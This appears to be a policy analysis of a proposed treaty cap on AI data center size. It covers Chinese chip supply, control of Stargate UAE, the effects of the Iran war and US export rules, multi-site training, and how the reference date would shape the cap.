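Memory is the other cause, and for now the more pressing one. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower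 type of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise that share to 11 percent. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be enough for several sites the size of today's Colossus 2, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that these forecasts may prove too low, since Huawei showed an accelerated chip roadmap in September.

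A change in American policy could narrow the gap much faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, possibly enough to build some of the world's largest data centers. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would have the peak computing power of two Colossus 2s. The small size of China's sites in any baseline would therefore partly reflect US export policy.

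### China's national stock

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It added up four sources:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
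| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models would need, gave nearly the same total. But ChinaTalk's count of domestic chips is probably out of date. It included 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The extra chips would add about 195,000 H100-equivalents.

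Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much computing capacity as ChinaTalk estimates for all of China. The five largest American sites together have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the top of ChinaTalk's range.

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, out of a world total of about 20 million. Even if the United States had all the rest, its advantage would be about six to one, compared with twelve to one between Colossus 2 and VNET Bayin. China's computing is more scattered than America's. The four Chinese sites above 100 MW hold only 16 percent of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, so a cap on site size would not affect most of those chips unless it were set very low.

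The computing that Chinese companies rent abroad would not count toward any site in China. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, and the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's figure is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Under a cap on site size, Malaysia would be the host state for those chips, even if a Chinese company were the only user. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes longer to travel over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, since the heavy data traffic in training is between chips at the same site. A reader commented on ChinaTalk's article that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

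### What outside observers may have missed

Cottier and Bye's search was broad, but it covered major hubs and examined only some sites in depth, so a developer could have a large cluster somewhere less obvious. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. If those were Ascend 910Cs, they would supply 38,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Zhangbei. At VNET Bayin's ratio, they would need only about 70 MW, and a site that small is easy to overlook.

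The number of chips in China limits how large a hidden site could be. If ChinaTalk is right that the country has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own soil, and the four known sites hold 289,000 of them, a hidden site as large as Colossus 2 would need nearly all the rest. Even if legal imports, smuggling and domestic production were all at the top of their estimated ranges, it would need about half of the national stock. Chinese companies compete for chips, so one of them is unlikely to have gathered that many unnoticed.

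A hidden site of 300,000 H100-equivalents is more plausible. It would need a sixth of the AI computing capacity in China and have more than twice as much as VNET Bayin. With Huawei chips, it would draw about 540 MW and need a conspicuous amount of cooling. Smuggled Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 could cut the power draw to about 250 MW, and the site could then look much like those Epoch has already found. With either type of chip, it would exceed a cap of 200 MW but not one of 1,000 MW.

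## Who controls the large sites in the Gulf?

The main AI site in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, a campus under construction outside Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). No single party controls it. At least five kinds of control matter, and they belong to different parties:

| Kind of control | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The UAE | Granting permits and power, sending inspectors, closing the site |
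| Chip ownership | Probably G42, an Emirati company | Renting out, selling or moving the chips |
| Operation | G42 and American partners | Running the machines and admitting customers |
| Use | OpenAI | Choosing which models to train or run |
| Export license | The US government | Allowing or stopping deliveries of new chips |

### Is the site foreign-owned?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42, an Emirati company, as the likely owner of the site's chips and OpenAI as their user. Stargate UAE therefore probably doesn't fit the way people often describe the Gulf's AI sites, with the host country providing land and power while American companies own the hardware.

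G42 is also close to the Emirati state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The same small group of people could therefore issue the host state's orders and make the chip owner's decisions.

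It is not certain who owns the chips in Abu Dhabi. Oracle, G42's partner on the project, owns the chips at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas. If Oracle owned the chips in Abu Dhabi too, the usual description would be right.

G42 also shares the job of running the site. When the governments unveiled the campus in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and operate it with several US companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). How they divide the work matters because whoever runs the machines day to day can usually see which customers are using them and cut off a customer's access.

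OpenAI is an American company, but it will serve many non-American users from Abu Dhabi. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce promoted the campus as a way for American companies to reach the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 km of the UAE.

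G42 may become an American company. It and its subsidiary Core42 can currently receive AI chips without a US license, but they must become US companies by 10 April 2027 to stay eligible, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the deadline as 6 April and says that approval expires automatically unless the US government gives notice otherwise. If G42 complied, a baseline that sorted sites by the owner's nationality would count Stargate UAE as American instead of Emirati, even if the same people still controlled the company.

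### What the UAE gave for the chips

The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In return, the UAE got access to Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced American technology.

The two governments call their framework the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes several commitments under it:

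- The UAE will take strict measures to keep the technology from being diverted to others.
- The two countries will tighten the identity checks on customers who want to use the chips.
- Only US hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and approved cloud providers may have the computing capacity.

The last commitment limits what G42 can do with chips it owns. For example, G42 could not rent the campus to a Chinese AI developer, whereas data center owners in Malaysia can because the rules there are looser. But an approved cloud provider does not have to be American, so G42's own cloud business could be approved under the framework.

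Emirati money is also going into the American side of the partnership. G42 is to lead a group of companies that will invest in AI infrastructure in the United States as well as the UAE. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they joined, Gulf investors would own a small part of OpenAI, which uses the site. They would not thereby own any chips, and might not have any say over how OpenAI used them.

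### How the United States controls the supply of chips

The US loosened its export rules for the UAE in July 2026. A final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls, moved the country into a group eligible for more license exceptions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau's reasons included the UAE's commitment to protect sensitive technology and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

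Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a system that approves recipients one at a time, so the rule does not open the UAE to AI chips in general. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list so far. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can also import AI chips without a license.

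Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have the same access, but state-owned corporations do not, according to Skadden. The host state could therefore buy and own chips itself.

The United States can still take a company off the list. Removing G42 would stop it from replacing its chips in Abu Dhabi or filling new buildings, though it would not switch off the chips already there. AI chips improve so quickly that a site without new ones would soon fall behind. Washington therefore has a great deal of influence over the site's future size, but much less over what its existing chips do.

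Epoch AI also cites reports of export agreements that would limit G42, Oracle or the two together to 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. It is unclear whether that limit still applies now that G42 no longer needs licenses.

If it does, it could slow the site down. At the ratio expected in Narvik, Norway, a year's allowance of Nvidia's new Rubin chips would supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The first cluster in Abu Dhabi should eventually have about 2 million, so filling it with only Rubins would take more than two years' allowance, and longer if the first buildings used older chips. To finish sooner, G42 would need a higher limit, unused allowance from earlier years, or chips that American companies import for themselves. In the last case, the site would have both Emirati and American chip owners.

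### How much of the site exists

Accounts of the project give three different sizes. The whole campus is to have 5 GW of capacity on 10 square miles. Stargate UAE is the first cluster on that campus, with 1 GW, and its first phase is two buildings totaling 200 MW.

| Stage | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost, including chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 253,000 | $7.6 billion | Complete, not confirmed to be running |
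| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion | Projected for January 2028 |
| Full campus | Up to 5,000 MW | No estimate | No estimate | Planned, under revision |

The figures for the first two stages come from Epoch AI. The 5 GW figure for the full campus may include cooling, in which case its IT power would be closer to 3,600 MW. Either way, the campus would be far larger than Colossus 2. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, says the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

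Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the first two buildings are complete. But there is no confirmation that they are running, and they may still be waiting for electricity, chips or testing. On 18 November, Epoch AI listed the site's current power as 0 MW and projected that both buildings would be operational on 1 December. Its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, when both buildings were partly constructed, so it estimated their progress by comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The 100 MW Ajman building is more than a year late and was also due this month.

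Under a treaty with a reference date in early December 2026, the UAE would have one large site, of 200 MW, if the baseline counted finished buildings, but might have none if it counted working chips.

Once running, the two buildings should have twice the computing capacity of VNET Bayin, the largest documented site in China. At its full 1,000 MW, Stargate UAE would have over a third more computing capacity than Colossus 2 has now, and slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips in China.

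The January 2028 date rests on optimistic assumptions about construction. As of November 2025, there was no clear sign of work on the other eight buildings that the cluster needs. Epoch AI calculated that the site would reach 1,000 MW by the third quarter of 2027 if work on all eight started the next month and took 18 months each. It then added some months because builders were more likely to stagger the work. It does not yet have images showing whether work started on time, and a war began in the region three months later.

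If the cluster meets its schedule, the UAE will have a site above 500 MW by the end of 2028. So far, only the United States has one. The cluster's projected size is exactly 1,000 MW, so it would just comply with a cap at that level. It would be about twice the size allowed under a cap of one million H100-equivalents.

### How the Iran war changed the plan

The United States and Israel bombed Iran in early 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

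Iran's armed forces then threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April they released a video with a map that they said showed the site, whose location had not been public. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

The UAE has responded by revising its plan, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection from air attack. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data.

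None of this is final. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

Spreading the UAE's capacity across more sites would change how many sites exceed a treaty's threshold without changing the total capacity. The next table assumes that the full 5,000 MW is IT power, the first 1,000 MW stays in one place, and the other 4,000 MW is split equally among sites far enough apart to count separately. The layouts are hypothetical because no revised plan is public.

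| Layout | Sites above 1,000 MW | Above 500 MW | Above 200 MW | Above 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus of 5,000 MW | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First cluster and 4 sites of 1,000 MW | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First cluster and 10 sites of 400 MW | 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| First cluster and 40 sites of 100 MW | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a 200 MW threshold, the count goes from one site to five, then to eleven, then back to one. Someone who saw only the count might think the UAE had expanded enormously or had hardly built anything. Under a 1,000 MW cap, the single campus would be five times too large, but every dispersed layout would comply. If the UAE dispersed its sites to protect them from Iranian missiles, it could therefore comply with the cap and still have all the computing capacity it had planned.

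The original campus covers only 26 square kilometers, so under Epoch's 10 km rule its buildings would probably still count as one site if they were rearranged within it. Data centers in different emirates would be separate sites even if G42 owned the chips in all of them.

Protecting the sites from attack could also make them harder to check. An underground data center still has to release its heat, but a designer trying to hide it from Iran would make the cooling equipment harder for satellites to spot. A treaty could require the UAE to declare its sites, though the government would have good reason to want the locations kept secret.

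### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, the country's main AI infrastructure company. Humain plans to build more than 6 GW of computing capacity in the country and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. That would be more capacity than the UAE's campus, but the figure is for a national plan and gives little indication of the size of any one site.

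It is unclear how much of the 6 GW is already running. The funding reported so far is an initial $2.5 billion that Humain wants to raise from Saudi and foreign investors. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 66 MW, and the full 6 GW would cost about $230 billion.

Qatar does not seem to have a documented AI site on this scale, running or under construction. For now, a baseline that counts only operating sites above 200 MW would probably include none in the Gulf, while one based on announced plans would include more than 11 GW in Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

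Some of that capacity is meant for American companies that are struggling to build at home. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are presenting themselves as having land, energy and willing governments.

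### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump threatened to put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump first said the government would not allow such projects, then said companies could build them if they paid. He also said the administration would block a proposed data center in Finland. The stated aim was to keep data centers and their jobs in the United States and to stay ahead of China.

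This was a sharp change from May 2025, when Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus. *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), from the Middle East business publication MEED, describes the threat as an added risk for $153 billion of planned data center projects in the region.

The tax had no legal form when Trump announced it. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that he had not yet told the officials who would have to carry it out, and Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) reports that he named no legal authority for it. The rate, the starting date and the companies that would pay are also unknown. Whether the tax covered existing sites could matter a great deal, since Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all run data centers abroad.

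A new federal tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections. The administration could obstruct overseas sites more easily through export controls, which it already uses. Four days before the threat, the Commerce Department moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Removing American companies and G42 from the list of approved recipients in the UAE would do more to stop Stargate UAE than most taxes.

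A tax on American builders might not currently apply to the site, because G42 is building it and probably owns the chips, while OpenAI only uses them. But if G42 becomes a US company by April, as the export rule requires, it could owe the tax for building data centers in the UAE.

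## Would a cap set near today's largest sites lock in national advantages?

A uniform cap near the size of today's largest sites would stop the leading countries from building bigger ones while leaving other countries free to reach the same size, so it would not by itself lock in the present ranking. The treaty would lock in national advantages if it exempted existing sites from a lower limit, fixed national totals at their present level, or left other countries unable to get chips.

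### The lock-in argument

The case that a cap would lock in advantages has five steps:

1. The largest AI sites are nearly all in the United States.
2. Large sites help developers train more capable models.
3. A treaty that takes today's largest site as its maximum forbids anyone to build a larger one.
4. Countries that are behind therefore lose their way of catching up.
5. The ranking on the day of signature becomes permanent.

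Step 4 is the weak one, because a country whose largest site has 200 MW can still catch up with a rival that has to stay at 1,000 MW. It loses only the chance to overtake the rival by building a bigger site, such as one of 2,000 MW.

Under existing plans, a cap of 1,246 MW, the present size of Colossus 2, would affect American sites first. Epoch AI expects at least five of them to exceed that size by mid-2028, and the cap would cut about 2,900 MW from those sites. VNET Bayin in China could still grow to its planned 700 MW, and Stargate UAE to 1,000 MW. The cap would also rule out some much larger foreign plans, such as the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, but nothing close to that size exists there yet.

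### An example with three countries

In this hypothetical example, Country A has five sites of 1,000 MW, B has one of 200 MW, and C has none. Over the next three years, A can build nine new sites, B six, and C three. B can also enlarge its existing site if the treaty permits it. Each country builds every site as large as the rules allow.

| Rule | A (MW) | B (MW) | C (MW) | Total (MW) | A's share |
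|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 5,200 | 96% |
| Uniform ceiling of 1,000 MW | 14 × 1,000 = 14,000 | 7 × 1,000 = 7,000 | 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 | 24,000 | 58% |
| Existing sites exempt, new ones limited to 200 MW | 5,000 + 9 × 200 = 6,800 | 200 + 6 × 200 = 1,400 | 3 × 200 = 600 | 8,800 | 77% |
| National totals frozen | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 5,200 | 96% |

Under the uniform ceiling, A's share falls by 38 percentage points, and all three countries end up with sites of the same size. A's lead over B still grows, from 4,800 MW to 7,000 MW.

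A's share stays at 77 percent because its old sites are exempt, not because the limit is low. If every site had to come down to 200 MW, including A's old ones, A would have 2,800 MW out of 4,800, which is 58 percent again. With no exemption, the shares depend on how many sites each country has (14, 7 and 3), not on the limit.

With the exemption, A's share of total capacity would keep falling as long as every country kept building, reaching 69 percent after another three years at the same pace. But the exemption would preserve A's advantage in site size, because A would remain the only country with 1,000 MW sites for as long as the treaty lasted.

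Frozen national totals lock in national advantages because they are based on what each country already has. A single limit on every country's total would let those with less capacity narrow the gap. If the limit were 5,000 MW, A would stay at 5,000, B would reach 5,000 and C would have 3,000, leaving A with 38 percent of their combined capacity.

### Which assumptions drive the result

Most of the fall from 96 to 58 percent comes from the assumption that B and C can build half of the new sites. Without a treaty, if A built its nine new sites at 2,000 MW each and B and C still built at 1,000 MW, A would have 23,000 of 33,000 MW, or 70 percent, so the ceiling accounts for only about 11 of the 38 points.

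Even those 11 points assume that A can build only nine new sites. If A is limited by money and chips instead, it could put the same hardware into eighteen sites of 1,000 MW and keep its 70 percent. Smaller sites might also be easier to power. Epoch AI identified 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and reports that utilities are often reluctant to sign very large contracts with a single AI customer.

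The assumption about chips matters more than the one about the number of sites. If B could get only enough chips to enlarge its old site to 1,000 MW, and C could get none, A would have 14,000 of the 15,000 MW, or 93 percent. That is barely lower than its share before the treaty, even though the treaty would treat all three countries alike.

China is closer to this version of B than to the one in the table, because Huawei's entire 2026 output would not fill one site the size of Colossus 2. If US export controls stayed in place, they would do much more than the cap to preserve the American lead.

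A cap in megawatts could also hold China back because its chips are less efficient. To match Colossus 2's computing capacity, China would need a site with about twice the power, and a ceiling of 1,246 MW would forbid that. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would allow it, so the lock-in argument is much stronger against a cap in megawatts.

If B's sites in the example got half as much computing from each megawatt as A's and C's, A would start with 98 percent of the computing capacity and still have 68 percent after three years under the uniform ceiling.

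C's three sites are also a generous assumption. At about $38 billion per 1,000 MW, they would cost roughly $114 billion, including the chips.

### Why the number of sites matters

A cap would make the largest sites equal in size, but a developer can link several sites and train one model on all of them. If linking works well, the country with the most sites at the cap could still carry out the largest training run.

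The next table shows how much difference linking could make in the example. It assumes that all three countries have sites as efficient as Colossus 2, that the chips achieve 30 percent of their peak speed, and that a run lasts 100 days. It leaves out any slowdown from linking.

| Country under the uniform ceiling | Largest run on one site | Largest run on all its sites |
|---|---|---|
| A, 14 sites | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
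| B, 7 sites | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| C, 3 sites | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

If countries did not link their sites, the cap would give A, B and C the same maximum computation for any single training run. If they did, A could train with twice as much computation as B and almost five times as much as C. A's lead over B would still be much smaller than at the start, when A could use 25 times as much computation as B with linked sites.

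Even one site at the ceiling would be very powerful. The 6 × 10²⁷ operations in the table are about twelve times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That site had about a quarter of Colossus 2's present capacity. A country that went from no large site to one could run many big experiments, even if its rivals had more sites.

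### Evidence on training across sites

Developers have trained models across several sites for years. Google trained Gemini across multiple sites, with several clusters at each, according to the technical notes *multicluster training*. Each group of 4,096 chips held a copy of the model and worked on its own share of the data. In this approach, called data parallelism, the copies have to exchange results after every step.

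*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips across several. In the 100,000-chip system, about 11 percent of network traffic passes between buildings. Links between Meta's buildings generally run from about ten to hundreds of kilometers, and those in this system are at the short end. Under Epoch's 10 km rule for what counts as one site, a developer might only have to move some buildings slightly farther apart to turn one site into two.

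The longest well-documented link between data centers training a single model is about 1,000 km. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in one data center, then repeated the training across two data centers that far apart. Training across the two sites ran at more than 96 percent of the single-site speed.

Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia. The company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes a manager who describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Its *Infinite scale* (2025) puts more emphasis on moving different kinds of work between the sites to keep the chips busy. Microsoft could use the network to try training a frontier model across the two states, but neither source shows that it has done so.

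These demonstrations are all small compared with what a country would want to do under a 1,000 MW ceiling. Even Meta's 100,000 chips are about a twelfth of what one 1,000 MW site could hold at Colossus 2's efficiency. In June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and had been demonstrated only below the frontier. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) also says developers normally train large models in one data center.

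Power shortages may change that habit even without a treaty. Li and colleagues expect future models to need millions of chips and say the grid cannot support that many in one place. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centers in different regions. If developers have to learn to link sites anyway, a cap on site size will constrain them less.

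### What linking costs

Epoch AI's example of a 10-gigawatt run connects 23 sites in a ring of fiber 4,800 km long. The calculation goes as follows:

- The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which requires about 1.8 million updates.
- To finish in 100 days, the sites have about 4.8 seconds for each update.
- Epoch allows 5 percent of that time for communication, or roughly 250 milliseconds.
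- Signals need about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber.
- With links that carry 6 petabits per second, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

Linking would therefore add at most five days to the run. Epoch estimates that laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, so the estimate depends on someone installing far more fiber than usual. Permits for cables that cross many states could also take a long time.

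Epoch still expects companies to prefer single campuses when they can get enough power. Spreading training across a network of sites adds points of failure and complicates the software, and a future training method might need faster communication than long-distance links can provide.

Meta's experience supports the point about software. Li and colleagues tested links that could carry only a sixteenth of the traffic the chips could send. For a conventional model, giving each location a different share of the data was 28 percent faster than giving each a different set of the model's layers. But for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, dividing the layers was 49 percent faster. A developer that chose the wrong arrangement could lose much of the benefit of its extra sites. Li and colleagues also found that data packets went missing more than 20 times as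 often between regions as within a building.

Google DeepMind has developed a training method that needs much less communication between sites. It builds on DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing its changes. The new version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets the other sites continue when one is slow or fails. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing internet connections between data centers can provide that bandwidth. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization over the same kind of network.

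The method hardly reduced the model's quality. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on standard tests, against 64.4 percent for conventionally trained ones. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), reports comparable results for models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, against 58 percent for a conventional system that could drop failed chips.

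Frontier models are far larger than 12 billion parameters, so these results don't prove that the method works at that scale. There is some reason to expect that it will, because *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which methods of this kind became more effective as models grew and sometimes beat conventional training.

Reddy used a simulation to test how good the fiber between sites has to be. On a small task, training suffered little when the sites sent 5 bits per number instead of the usual 16 and lost the connection in 2 percent of exchanges. The test model had only 22,000 parameters, and Reddy notes that nobody has yet measured what a language model needs late in training.

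A treaty could try to stop sites from being linked by limiting the speed of the connections between them. Such a limit would easily catch Epoch's design, but Google's method would be harder to catch. If the bandwidth Google's method needs grew in proportion to model size, the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch's example would require roughly 12 to 30 terabits per second. MAREA could carry several times that much, and Epoch's design uses at least 200 times as much. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that inspectors would have to check what the sites were computing as well as the cables between them.

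Low-communication training could also help countries that are behind. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips in one run and matched the results of a fully synchronized run. A country with older, newer and imported chips at several modest sites might be able to pool them similarly, although chips from different manufacturers would be harder to combine. China, whose computing is scattered, could benefit more from this than from permission to build one very large site.

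### How much the reference date matters

If the treaty caps sites at a fixed size, such as 1,000 MW, the reference date affects only which sites qualify for an exemption. If it instead caps them at the size of the largest site existing on that date, the date also determines the cap.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. This estimate rests on only ten observations. When Epoch randomly varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. At any of these rates, waiting a year to set a cap near the size of the largest sites would at least double the cap.

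The table below shows the ceiling that different dates would produce. The last two rows are forecasts that Epoch made in June 2026.

| Reference date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 0.2 times |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 0.3 times |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 0.5 times |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Same |
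| October 2027 | Google Goodnight | 2,000,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 | 2.5 times |

The size of the largest site grows in jumps. Epoch does not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the cap would be similar for any cutoff date between now and next summer, apart from some planned growth at Colossus 2. Once the new sites open, a cutoff date a few months later could make the cap much higher. Negotiators who wanted a low cap would have a reason to settle on a date before then.

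A later date would also make the cap harder for other countries to reach. At Huawei's 2026 rate of chip production, filling a site as large as Hyperion would be in January 2028 would take more than four years, compared with 20 months for one the size of today's Colossus 2. A higher cap would allow China to build larger sites, but only countries with plenty of chips could use most of the extra room.

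A cap in megawatts would be less sensitive to the date chosen than a cap on computing capacity, because part of the growth in capacity comes from better chips. Epoch expects the largest site in the second quarter of 2028 to have 1.8 times the power of Colossus 2 today.

### The rush to build before the date

Announcing a reference date in advance would reward anyone who could finish a large site before it. If the cap were the size of the largest site existing on that date, one company could raise it for the whole world by completing one huge site. If the treaty instead exempted existing sites, each extra large site finished in time would give its owner a site too large for latecomers to build under the treaty.

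The countries in the example show how the second kind of rush could work. Suppose the treaty exempts existing sites and limits new ones to 200 MW, but the date is a year away. A finishes three of its nine new sites at 1,000 MW in that year, while B and C cannot build so quickly. A then has 9,200 MW after three years:

- Five old sites of 1,000 MW supply 5,000 MW.
- Three sites built in the rush supply 3,000 MW.
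- Six later sites of 200 MW supply 1,200 MW.

B and C still have 1,400 and 600 MW, so A's share is 82 percent instead of 77. If B and C could rush at the same pace, with B finishing two sites and C one, A's share would be only 68 percent. But the world would then have 13,600 MW, compared with 8,800 MW if the date had been immediate. A rush by all three countries would therefore make the shares more equal but defeat much of the purpose of the cap.

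American companies would be well placed to win such a race. A year's notice would be enough for the fastest builders and for anyone with a half-finished site. Grid connections could delay the others. In the United States, requests for more than 200 MW have taken over 55 months to process, which favors companies that can install their own generators.

The cost of joining the rush would depend on how inspectors measured existing sites. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each gigawatt of server power typically cost $44 billion, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. If the baseline counted electrical capacity, an owner could put up the buildings and cooling before the date for about a third of the full cost and buy the chips later. Counting only installed and working chips would close that loophole, but it would favor countries that already had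 the chips.

Negotiators could avoid most of the rush by choosing a date that had already passed when they announced it. Old satellite images would help them establish what existed then, though not precisely. For the largest sites, Epoch expects that 80 percent of the time its capacity estimates will be within a factor of 1.3 and its opening dates within three months. At the recent rate of growth, the size of the largest site increases by about 35 percent in three months. Governments would also have to keep their negotiating plans quiet, since companies might start building as soon as a date seemed likely.

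Some of the construction would happen without any treaty. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to open large sites quickly, and shortages of chips and power limit how much faster they could go. In the rush, companies would probably mostly finish planned sites earlier and make them larger, and start few entirely new ones.

### Leads that a size ceiling would leave alone

Sites of equal size would not give countries equal AI capabilities. Under a cap in megawatts, a country with better chips would still get more computing from each site. Even under a cap in H100-equivalents, that country's sites could be cheaper to run and have faster memory.

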